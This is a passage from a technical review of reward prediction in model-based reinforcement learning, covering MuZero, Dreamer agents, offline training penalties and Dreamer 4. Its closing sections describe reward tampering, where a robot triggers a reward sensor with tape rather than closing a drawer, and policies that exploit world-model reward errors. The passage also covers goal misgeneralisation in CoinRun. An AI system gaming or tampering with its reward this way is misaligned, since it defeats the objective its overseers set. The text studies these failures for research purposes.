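In the first and easiest test, the model had to predict rewards for the policy that had collected its training data, from states that this policy visits, and no further ahead than in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The error was close to zero over the shortest horizons but grew steadily with each additional step, so MuZero's model was not fully value equivalent even for its own policy.

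### Unlikely sequences and future policies

He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions and Lunar Lander has four, so both have 256 sequences per state. They ranked the sequences at each state by how likely the agent was to choose them, then averaged the prediction errors for each rank. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments. This pattern became clearer with training, possibly because the agent's policy became more deterministic and left more sequences untried.

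Lack of data is the obvious explanation for worse predictions on unlikely action sequences, but these sequences may also be harder to predict. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up. A head that always predicts 1 is exactly right for any sequence that keeps the pole up, and a trained agent mostly chooses such sequences. The sequences it avoids include those where the reward stops, and always predicting 1 fails on them. One could separate the two explanations by looking only at unlikely sequences that earn the same rewards as likely ones. The distinction matters little for the search, which has to compare good sequences with bad ones whatever the cause of the errors.

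Most of the 256 sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so He and colleagues also tested policies worth finding. They used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching deeper in that model won't find it.

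This pattern was less clear in Breakout. Five steps may be too few for two Breakout policies to earn different rewards, since the ball takes time to reach the bricks. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three environments, the mismatch between models and policies became more pronounced. The errors were also much larger overall, as expected with a horizon so much longer than the training unrolls.

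### Searching without the policy's suggestions

In each latent state, MuZero's policy head gives every action a probability, and the search tries likely actions first. He et al. call these probabilities the policy prior, a term unrelated to Dreamer's prior states. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also removed the value head from the search, which instead continued each path with random actions in the model and added up the predicted rewards.

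| Environment | Learned model, equal probabilities | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but far below search with the true model | Better than the policy prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy prior alone |

The gains in the last column appeared only with enough simulations, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander they were much smaller than with the true model. Both models used the same random continuations, so the weakness of random play can't explain the difference.

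However, this test is harsher than MuZero's normal search. In Lunar Lander the planning horizon was 128 steps, but the model was unrolled for only ten in training. Random actions also produce the kind of sequence that the model predicts badly. An ordinary MuZero would stop unrolling much earlier and use its value head's estimate, so its performance might drop less without the prior than that of these agents did.

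### How the prior keeps a false reward out of the search

AlphaZero already used a policy prior, which saves search time. With a perfect model, a search without the prior eventually finds the same good moves, so the prior's advantage should shrink as the number of simulations grows. With the learned model, He et al. found that the advantage did not shrink quickly. They concluded that the prior also keeps the search among sequences that the model predicts accurately.

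The formula for selecting an action shows how this works. At each node, the search picks the action a with the highest score:

score = Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average return the search has found so far for action a, and π(a) is the action's probability under the prior. N is the number of visits to all actions at the node, and N(a) is the number of visits to a. The factor c is about 1.25 for small searches.

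Suppose a node has two actions. Action A has a prior of 0.95 and a value of 0.5, which the model predicts correctly. Action B has a prior of 0.05 and is really worth 0.2, but a false reward would make the model value it at 0.8. The Q of an untried action starts at 0. After 49 visits to A and none to B, the scores are

A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.95 × 7 / 50 = 0.67,

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 7 / 1 = 0.44.

The search visits A again, and in 50 simulations it never reaches the false reward. With equal priors of 0.5, it tries B on the third simulation, gets a value of 0.8, and gives B about 40 of the 50 visits. The agent would then usually play B, the worse action.

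He and colleagues checked this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior instead of equal priors, the search stayed closer to the actions the policy favours, and the predicted rewards along its simulated paths were more accurate. This supports their explanation directly, but only in the simplest environment and at one stage of training.

The protection is limited because once the search has tried B, it gives the false 0.8 full weight. During training, MuZero also mixes random noise into the prior at the root of the tree, with a weight of 0.25 in the Cart Pole and Lunar Lander agents. If the noise were split equally between the two actions, B's prior would rise to about 0.16, and the search would try B after about 15 simulations. The agent might then play B, receive the true reward, and correct the model.

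A low prior makes the search less likely to try an action, whether the action is good or bad. If B were really worth 0.8, a search of 50 simulations without noise would miss it. A MuZero agent therefore tends to improve through small changes to its current behavior, and each change supplies data for the next.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) turns this kind of caution into an explicit rule. In one of its examples, a model predicts a reward of 20 in a region that the agent rarely visits, where the true reward is negative. The error hardly affects the average loss, but the best policy under the model goes directly to that region. The rule limits each update so that an action's new probability is between 2 − C and C times its old one, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action with a probability of 0.04 can rise only to 0.06 in one update and needs at least eight updates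 to reach 1. The agent collects new data along the way, so it can discover the negative reward before it always chooses that action.

Delgrange and colleagues proved that updates within these limits steadily improve the policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the agent knows the true advantage of each action. They also bounded the error from using a learned model instead. MuZero's prior does not guarantee steady improvement, because a large enough false value can outweigh the prior.

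### How much the search contributes

Before this work, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, asked where MuZero's search helps. They trained versions of the agent on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9×9 Go, simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The scores below are medians, scaled so that an untrained policy scores 0 and the full agent scores 100.

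| Where the agent used deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it provided better targets and data. In a separate comparison of fully trained agents, searching in the final test added only 7.4 points. Increasing the search to 625 simulations per move gave a median score 4.7 points below that of the normal search, which used 50 or fewer in most tasks.

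This fits the later finding that the model is accurate mainly for action sequences the current policy is likely to take. During training, the search only has to find a slightly better action, and the agent soon gets real data about that action. By the end of training, the policy head has learned most of what the search could find.

Errors in the value head, as well as in the model, are a reason to keep the search close to the policy. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the normal search with a breadth-first one, which tries actions in order and ignores the prior. Scores fell sharply even when this search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulated steps are enough to try every action once, yet choosing the action with the highest resulting value was much worse than following the policy head alone. The simulator gave correct rewards and next states, so the errors must have come from the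 value head, which was evidently unreliable after actions that the agent seldom takes.

Hamrick and colleagues kept the value head but replaced the learned model with the simulator, while He and colleagues used the learned model without the value head. The value head in the first study and the model in the second were unreliable for action sequences the policy rarely takes, so the policy prior protects the search from the errors of both components.

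The difference in method may also explain why the studies disagree about how much a perfect model would help. With the normal search, replacing the learned model with the real simulator typically raised the scores of Hamrick and colleagues' agents by only about 2 points. The simulator helped He and colleagues' agents much more in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but their search had no value head and depended entirely on predicted rewards.

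### A wrong latent state or a wrong reading of it

As with the lander's crashes, a wrong reward for a rare sequence can come from an error in the unrolled latent state or in the head's prediction from that state. The value prediction error doesn't distinguish these sources, and He and colleagues did not compare predictions from observed and imagined states.

In He and colleagues' first result, one-step predictions, which start from a fresh encoding of a real observation, were very accurate on the agent's own play. This suggests that the reward head predicts well from fresh encodings in familiar situations, and that the errors begin with unrolling. For rare sequences, He and colleagues report only the error of the whole sum. To find the source of that error, one could play the rare sequence in the real environment, encode the observation just before each reward, and predict the reward from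 that encoding. If the error disappeared, unrolling would be the cause.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examines how MuZero arranges its latent states. The researchers trained MuZero on Mountain Car, a task with only two variables (a car's position and velocity), and used a latent state of four numbers. The encoder recovered most of the layout of the two variables, though it wasn't trained to. But when the researchers ran one successful trajectory through the encoder and the dynamics model, the two networks' states lay in completely different regions of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

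The separation between encoded and unrolled states may be harmless, but it can waste data, because what the head learns about an encoded state may not carry over to an unrolled state that represents the same situation. De Vries and colleagues therefore proposed a consistency loss.

None of He and colleagues' agents had such a loss. For Breakout they used EfficientZero's code without its additions to MuZero, and they note that their conclusions may not carry over to agents with extra losses. All three environments were also deterministic, and the latent states had only eight numbers in Cart Pole and ten in Lunar Lander, so larger agents might generalise better to rare sequences.

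In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games, and added a consistency loss on the Atari games. Errors in the unrolled states still accumulated, and were generally larger when the final model predicted games from the start of training, which no longer resembled its own play. In Pong, the reward error spiked regularly where the model predicted a point at the wrong moment, the same timing problem that DreamSmooth and EfficientZero address. The consistency loss evidently doesn't stop errors from accumulating, but Guei and colleagues tested only recorded games, so the loss might still reduce errors on rare action sequences.

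They also found that MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages many predictions. In Go, the average was much more accurate than single values from unrolled states, because some values were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors mostly had the same sign. A false reward that makes a whole branch look better also causes errors of the same sign, so averaging within that branch won't remove them.

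Performance in Go and Gomoku rose with the number of simulations, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man it fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. A larger search goes deeper and tries more unlikely actions, so it relies more on the predictions that He and colleagues found to be least accurate.

### A new policy inside an old Dreamer model

Dreamer has no search that stays close to the policy, so its main protection against false reward predictions is more play in the real environment. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) removed this protection in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained DreamerV3 and four related agents on Pong, froze each agent's final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Of the four, DIAMOND predicts images with a diffusion model, TWISTER and STORM predict latent states with Transformers, and Simulus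 predicts discrete tokens.

In a second experiment, they continued training the original policy for 50% longer, with or without further updates to the world model. The agent kept playing the real game in both cases. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy in the frozen model | Longer training, model updated | Longer training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
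| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

STORM shows the dependence on the policy most clearly. Its original policy kept a score of 20.0 with the frozen model, while a new policy trained in the same model lost every point. Simulus shows a similar contrast. DreamerV3's model could not maintain the performance of even the policy it was trained alongside, though that policy was already weak.

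The new policies also did worse than the original agents beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, they scored lower in 23 with DreamerV3, 22 with TWISTER, 22 with Simulus, and all 26 with STORM. DIAMOND took too much compute to test on all the games.

Lu and colleagues then let a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside the frozen Pong models. The generated images had looked consistent under the agents' own policies, but now the ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. As in the MuZero result, the model's errors became apparent when a policy other than the agent's own chose the actions.

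Dreamer-type models seem to share MuZero's dependence on the policy's own data, but the evidence is less direct. Lu and colleagues did not measure how reward errors varied with the likelihood of the action sequence, so a new policy could have failed because of wrong rewards, wrong images or both. They used one training seed per agent. They froze the models halfway and three quarters of the way through normal training. Earlier freezing should have done more damage, but for DIAMOND it did less, and Simulus scored higher with a frozen model at every stage. They call the support for their explanation partial.

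In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3 on 31 tasks. Agents that learned only from another agent's recorded data commonly did worse than the agent that had collected it.

Lu and colleagues tested a remedy that uses a segmentation model to mark the ball in each recorded frame and gives the world model an extra reconstruction loss, equal to the average squared error over the marked pixels. Because this loss is an average, it doesn't shrink with the size of the object. Suppose the ball covers four pixels, or 12 colour values, and the decoder is off by 1 on each value. These errors add 12 to DreamerV3's summed image loss. The extra loss, scaled to match an image of 12,288 values and given a weight of 0.1, adds about 1,229.

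Lu and colleagues trained each model with and without the extra loss on the same 100,000 recorded steps, then trained a policy on the images each frozen model generated.

| World model | Without the ball loss | With the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four of the five models improved, although all the policies still lost on average. STORM's main problem was that its model responded badly to actions, which a sharper ball doesn't fix.

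The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the ball loss and reported the best one for each model, which they chose using the same kind of test. For DreamerV3, the other two weights gave −21.0, which is worse than no ball loss. The recorded data also mattered. When Simulus learned from steps collected by STORM rather than by DIAMOND, its score without the ball loss rose from −16.8 to 1.0, a larger gain than the ball loss gave any model.

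The test is also a poor measure of how accurately the models predict the size of a reward. Lu and colleagues converted the models' continuous reward predictions to −1, 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.1, before a policy learned from them, so a prediction of only 0.2 for a won point would be converted to 1.

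## Dreamer agents trained on a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and doesn't act in the environment until training is over. This suits robots, which can do damage while half trained, and fields such as driving that already have large amounts of recorded behaviour. For a Dreamer agent, errors in the reward head do the most harm in this setting, because the policy trains on predicted rewards and no new experience can correct them. If the head wrongly predicts a reward for closing an empty gripper, the agent will keep practising this in imagination until training ends.

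### Choosing the plan that looks best

Training a policy favours actions with high predicted returns, and this selects for overestimates. Suppose 100 plans would each earn a true return of 10, and the model's estimate of each has independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is typically about 12.5, which is 2.5 too high. This overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000, so it grows as the search becomes more thorough.

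In practice, the noise is larger where data are scarce. Suppose 90 of the plans stay close to recorded behaviour and have noise of 0.5, while the other 10 depart from it and have noise of 2. The highest estimate among the 90 is then about 1.2 too high, and the highest among the 10 is about 3.1 too high. One of the 10 has the highest estimate overall about 95 per cent of the time.

Each update to Dreamer's actor makes actions with high predicted returns more likely, which over thousands of updates has a similar effect to choosing the best plan from a list. Similar plans tend to share the same error, so 100 of them give the agent fewer chances to find a large overestimate than 100 plans with independent errors would. Underestimates also go uncorrected in an offline agent, but they only make it miss good plans, whereas overestimates make it pursue bad ones.

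### A penalty for disagreement

A common defence is to lower the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) does this in an agent called LOMPO, which has one encoder and several dynamics models that each predict the next latent state. Because these models are trained on the same data, their predictions should differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. The more they differ, the more LOMPO subtracts from the predicted reward.

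Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, applied the idea to DreamerV2. Their agent, Offline DV2, first trains the world model on the dataset, with seven dynamics models, and then trains the policy in imagination. The reward at each imagined step is

penalised reward = r − λ · Σ (μ(k) − μ̄)².

Here r is the reward head's prediction, μ(k) is the prediction of dynamics model k, μ̄ is the average over the models, and λ, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three models, the latent state is a single number, and λ is 10. If the models predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the squared differences from the average add up to 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2, so a predicted reward of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If they predict 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the penalty is 1.8 and the reward becomes −0.9.

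LOMPO's experiments give the clearest evidence that such a penalty can help, because Rafailov and colleagues also trained a similar agent without one. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Task and dataset | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, expert data | 75.8 | 24.5 |
| Robot claw turning a screw, expert data | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, expert data | 96.1 | 0.2 |
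| Robot arm opening a door, medium and expert data | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Robot arm opening a door, expert data | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The penalty determined whether the agent succeeded on the pen task and on the door task with mixed data, but it made little difference on the claw task. With only expert data, both agents failed to open the door, although an agent that imitated the recorded actions scored 97.4.

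### Better data and a worse agent

Lu and colleagues examined the effect of the dataset more closely by building V-D4RL, a benchmark made from images of three simulated robots, with five datasets for each. The random dataset contains random actions, and the mixed one contains the experience of an agent that was still learning. The medium and expert datasets come from trained policies, and the fifth combines them. Most datasets have 100,000 steps. The scores below are averages over six runs, out of a maximum of 100.

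| Dataset | Walker, recorded average | Walker, Offline DV2 | Walker, imitation | Cheetah, recorded average | Cheetah, Offline DV2 | Cheetah, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 28.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 14.5 | 56.5 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 61.6 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 44.0 | 34.1 | 40.9 | 52.4 | 17.2 | 51.6 |
| Medium and expert | 70.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 70.7 | 10.4 | 57.5 |
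| Expert | 97.0 | 4.8 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 67.4 |

Offline DV2 learned to walk about seven times better than the behaviour in its training data when that data was random, but only about as well as a robot that moves at random when it was trained on expert data. On the third robot, a humanoid, it failed with every dataset. These scores are from a 2022 agent and don't indicate what current world models can achieve.

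The reward head may be the cause. A walker can earn at most 1 point per step, and even the worst expert episode averaged 0.91. A head that always predicted 0.97 would be nearly right on every episode in the dataset, but it would also predict 0.97 for a robot lying on the ground. Lu and colleagues did not check the head's predictions for fallen robots. The dynamics model was also trained on almost no falls, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two failed.

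The penalty should have kept the policy away from such states. To see why it didn't, Lu and colleagues computed the penalty for 1,024 states from the random walker dataset, using models trained on different datasets. It averaged 0.341 in the model trained on medium data, but only 0.262 in the model trained on expert data, for which these states should have been the least familiar. The penalty in the expert-data model also varied less from state to state. A penalty that is nearly the same everywhere lowers the scores of all plans by nearly the same amount, so it does little to change which plan looks best.

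Increasing the expert data from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the walker's score only from 4.8 to 7.1, whereas the same increase in random data raised it from 28.7 to 49.9. Variety in the data seems to matter more than quantity. Lu and colleagues also trained Offline DV2 on LOMPO's expert data for the walker, in which returns have a standard deviation of 82 points out of 1,000, compared with 12 in V-D4RL's expert data. The agent scored 59.4, though results varied widely between runs.

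Imagining fewer steps also helped. Offline DV2 scored 15.8 per cent lower on average with DreamerV2's usual 15 steps than with 5. The walker's score on random data fell from 28.7 to 16.9, but the cheetah's scores on random and mixed data hardly changed. Lu and colleagues think the policy exploits the model's errors in longer sequences, even with the penalty, because the agent can't collect real data to correct them. Dynamics errors also accumulate over longer sequences whether or not the policy exploits them, and a final score doesn't separate the two effects. Imagining only 2 steps instead of 5 also lowered the average, by 6.1 per cent, because the policy then trains on little beyond the recorded states.

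### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement measures how much the models differ from each other, not how wrong they are. Suppose seven models all overestimate a quantity by 5 and each adds independent noise of 1. Their predictions scatter by only about 1, although each is off by about 5. Adding more models would give a better estimate of the noise but wouldn't reveal the shared error.

Offline DV2 has two obvious sources of shared error. The first is that all seven models take the same recurrent vector h as input and predict only the discrete codes z, so an error in h affects them all. Lu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the penalty is poorly calibrated. The second is that the agent has only one reward head. If all seven models make the same prediction, that a drawer will be almost closed, and the head predicts a reward of 0.9 where the true reward is 0, the penalty is 0 and the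 policy receives the full 0.9.

Something like this may have happened to LOMPO on a real robot. For a drawer-closing task, Rafailov and colleagues used 1,000 recorded sequences of a robot arm at a desk. People labelled 200 images as showing an open or closed drawer, and a classifier trained on these labels supplied the rewards. The robot reached the handle and pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 trials, but fully closed it in only 19. The agent without a penalty never succeeded.

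Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the classifier misclassified slightly open drawers as closed. They did not test this, and a weak push could also explain the five incomplete attempts. If they are right, the dynamics penalty got the robot to the drawer but couldn't help with the last few centimetres, where the reward was wrong. The classifier was separate from the world model, so joint training did not cause the original error, but a reward head trained on the classifier's outputs would learn the same error.

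The theory behind the penalty has the same limitation. For a model with the correct rewards, the penalised return is never higher than the true return, provided that

penalty ≥ r_max / (1 − γ) · D.

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and D is the share of probability that the dynamics model assigns to the wrong next states. With a largest reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a D of 0.05, the penalty has to be at least 5. Nobody knows D in practice, so disagreement serves as a rough substitute. LOMPO's derivation uses the same reward function for the real environment and the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the reward head.

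An ensemble of reward heads would detect some of these errors, but only where the heads' predictions differ. If all the heads are trained on the same 200 labeled images and none shows a slightly open drawer, they may well make the same wrong prediction.

### Imagined and real returns in newer work

Later studies, including the 31-task comparison by Chen and colleagues, confirm that offline training remains difficult for Dreamer agents, but few measure how far imagined returns exceed real ones. In *Semantic World Models* (2025), a Dreamer agent trained on a fixed dataset with sparse rewards succeeded in 1.33 per cent of attempts, averaged over three robot tasks. An online version succeeded every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed dataset, because the online agent also had more frequent rewards and always started from the same position.

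*Biased Dreams* still provides the most direct measurement, showing that predicted rewards were too high over long imagined sequences. *When the World Model Lies*, a preprint by Khassanov (2026), claims a much larger gap, with DreamerV3 imagining rewards 50 times higher than the real ones in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Some of the preprint's results are model-predicted, so the figure needs independent confirmation. The preprint is also about sparse rewards rather than fixed datasets, and a ratio is hard to interpret when the real reward is close to zero, since imagining 0.5 instead of 0.01 gives the same factor of 50 as imagining 50 instead of 1.

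AntMaze can also make offline agents look better at predicting rewards than they are. Like earlier model-based work, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) gives the agent a ready-made function that determines when an episode ends. Termination in this setup means success, so the function reveals where the reward is. The paper therefore compares its AntMaze scores only with those of two methods that use the same function.

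Researchers still use uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies them to physical robots and identifies accumulating errors and unfamiliar states as the main problems in long imagined sequences.

### Dreamer 4 learns in three phases

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It doesn't use a disagreement penalty, and it differs from earlier Dreamers in when the reward loss can change the network.

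1. **World model.** An encoder, here called a tokenizer, learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them, and is then frozen. A large transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. No rewards enter this phase.
2. **Policy and reward.** The transformer receives an extra input that specifies a task, such as mining iron ore. A policy head learns to predict the human player's actions, and a reward head learns to predict whether the player completed the task. The transformer continues to learn from video as well.
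3. **Imagination.** The transformer generates sequences from recorded starting points, with actions chosen by the policy. The reward head scores them, and only the policy and a new value head keep learning.

Reward gradients therefore reach the shared transformer only in the second phase, after it has learned to predict video. They never reach the tokenizer, so if it has dropped a small object, the reward loss can't restore it. The same limit applies when a new reward is learned from an existing latent state. The frame tokens can't attend to the task input, so the choice of task doesn't directly influence the predicted video. But the reward head uses features that the transformer computes from the frames, and gradients from its loss can change the weights that produce them.

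The head predicts the rewards for the current step and the next eight, using DreamerV3's binned output. The predictions for later steps don't depend on the actions in between, so they reflect what the human players usually did next. Hafner and colleagues also divide each loss by a running estimate of its typical size, which should prevent the kind of imbalance that HarmonyDream corrects. They did not train a version with the reward gradient stopped, so the gradient's effect on the transformer is unknown.

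Dreamer 4 gives a reward of 1 only for completing one of 20 tasks. These rewards are rare, so half of the training sequences come from successful attempts. The dynamics loss uses only the other half, a uniform sample of the recordings, because a model trained on too many successes would generate them too often. Hafner and colleagues mention no such restriction for the reward head. Successes are more common in its training data than in play, which could make it predict too much reward when a scene is ambiguous.

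The transformer and the reward head stay fixed during imagination. Also updating the transformer brought small gains, but it took more computation and required continuing the dynamics and reward losses so that the model didn't lose what it had learned.

### How Dreamer 4 stays close to human play

In the third phase, the loss includes 0.3 times the KL divergence from the new policy to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. This keeps the new policy close to the copy, much as the policy prior keeps MuZero's search near familiar actions. If there are two actions and the copy gives one of them a probability of 0.01, raising this to 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the loss, while raising it to 0.5 adds about 0.48. The policy can therefore change slightly with little penalty, but a large change is worthwhile only if imagined rollouts strongly favor it.

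This method needs no estimate of uncertainty, so it also limits the damage from errors that every model would share. However, it makes good actions that human players rarely took harder to learn.

The policy update also ignores the size of an advantage, which is the difference between an action's estimated return and the value head's prediction. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A false reward of 100 therefore doesn't produce a larger update for an action than a false reward of 1, as long as both make the advantage positive. The update still goes in the wrong direction, and a large false reward can give positive advantages to more of the earlier actions.

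### Diamonds from recorded play

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 real Minecraft episodes of 60 minutes each. The middle column shows the policy's results after the second phase, when it had only been trained to imitate human play.

| Item obtained | Imitation only | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
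| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, but it did so in only 7 of the 1,000 episodes. The increase for the iron pickaxe is therefore much firmer evidence that imagination helped. The agent also reached the iron pickaxe faster, taking an average of 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0 in the episodes where it succeeded.

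The two policies share the same world model, so the gain must come from the third phase, which trained the policy on predicted rewards. The reward head was evidently accurate enough on imagined states to improve real behaviour. It need not have been accurate everywhere, since the lander's policy also learned to land despite the small penalty for imagined crashes.

Predicting reward was also easier than the number of steps needed to get a diamond suggests. A fixed list of tasks guides the agent through each episode, starting with mining logs and crafting planks. The reward head only has to detect when each short task is complete, and the agent doesn't have to work out the order of the tasks from a single reward at the end.

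### Does the head recognise imagined success?

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap state on the project's web page that the reward model "has accurately learned to identify task success even for imagined scenarios". They support this with videos of the agent practising two tasks in imagination. Neither the page nor the paper gives an error rate.

In the paper's closest test, a person played inside the world model and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In Oasis, a competing model, the player completed only 5. This is good evidence that the transformer predicts the results of a person's actions, but the test did not involve the reward head.

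The known weaknesses of the imagined video also matter for rewards. Inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time, and 8 of the 20 tasks involve crafting an item, which then appears in the inventory. The model also sees only the last 9.6 seconds, so it can't use earlier events to judge whether a task is complete.

The model adds noise to the recorded frames the head trains on, which may make the head more tolerant of imperfect imagined frames. But random noise differs from the errors that a policy finds by seeking reward.

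A direct test would have people watch imagined sequences and mark each success without knowing the head's prediction. The share of predicted successes that people reject would be the false-positive rate. The test should include sequences from the policy before and after training in imagination. If the rate rises, the policy has learned to reach states that the head wrongly rewards, even if the head remains as accurate on recorded play.

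### Several reward rules that fit the same data

A reward head can be right on every recorded step and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose a robot earns 1 for picking up a mug, and in every recording the mug is on the left shelf and other items are on the right. The latent state has one coordinate for the object (1 for the mug, 0 otherwise) and one for the place (1 for the left shelf, 0 for the right). A linear reward head predicts

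reward = a · object + b · place.

Any weights that add up to 1 fit the recordings perfectly.

| Item picked up | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, left shelf (recorded) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other item, right shelf (recorded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug, right shelf (never recorded) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Other item, left shelf (never recorded) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Testing the head on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because object and place coincide there too. The robot also cannot move the mug to find out, because the dataset is fixed.

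The rule the head learns depends on how training proceeds. If both weights start at 0 and learn by gradient descent, they receive equal gradients and end at 0.5 each. If the encoder instead represents place more strongly, with 2 for the left shelf, perhaps because a shelf covers more of the image than a mug, the weight for place grows twice as fast. The weights then end at 0.2 for object and 0.4 for place. The head predicts 0.2 for the mug on the right shelf and 0.8 for another item on the left, so the policy would favor picking up the wrong item.

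Joint training can strengthen this preference, because the place coordinate has twice the weight and therefore receives twice the reward gradient. Reconstruction may keep information about the mug in the latent state, but it doesn't make the reward head use that information.

Several reward heads might reveal the ambiguity if they start from different weights. With both coordinates at 0 or 1 again, a head that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). They predict 0.7 and 0.2 for the mug on the right shelf, and this disagreement would be a useful warning. Two linear heads that both start at zero would learn the same rule and agree on 0.5, although the data support the other rules equally well.

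A few recordings of the mug on the right shelf would remove the ambiguity, although the reward head might learn from them slowly, as it does from other rare rewards.

The same confusion can arise without a reward head. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained model-free agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped skilfully over obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

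These agents learned only a policy and a value estimate, so the experiment isn't evidence about reward heads. A world-model agent could make the same mistake, but its reward head would make the mistake easier to detect. Researchers could show the agent one image of the coin in the middle of the level and another of the end of the level without the coin, then compare the predicted rewards before the agent acts.

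### Reward function and reward signal

What the reward head should predict is also ambiguous. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an agent that tries to obtain a high reward signal and one that judges future states by its current reward function. The signal is the number the agent receives at each step, and the function is a rule that assigns a reward to a state.

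Suppose a sensor gives a robot a reward of 1 when a drawer is closed, but the robot could trigger the sensor with a piece of tape. An agent that correctly predicts the signal expects a reward of 1 for using the tape, while an agent whose reward function depends on the drawer's position expects 0 because the drawer is still open. Everitt and colleagues argue that evaluating plans with the current reward function removes the incentive to tamper with that function, because the agent would not use the changed function to judge the plan. The agent could still have an incentive to falsify the function's inputs.

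Dreamer combines elements of both agents. Its reward head learns to predict recorded signals, but in imagination it assigns rewards to latent states. In Dreamer 4, the head is fixed throughout the third phase, so the policy can't gain by changing it. The head could still reward either a closed drawer or a triggered sensor. If the two always occur together in the recordings, both rules fit the data, as with the mug and the shelf.

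New experience would not necessarily show that the reward depends on the drawer. An online agent that tried the tape would receive a reward of 1, store it, and train its head to predict 1 for tape. Further play trains the head to match the reward signal, whatever caused it. An offline agent never sees the result of its own tampering, so its head can't learn from it. But the head may already predict a reward for the tape if the recorded data don't show what the reward depends on.
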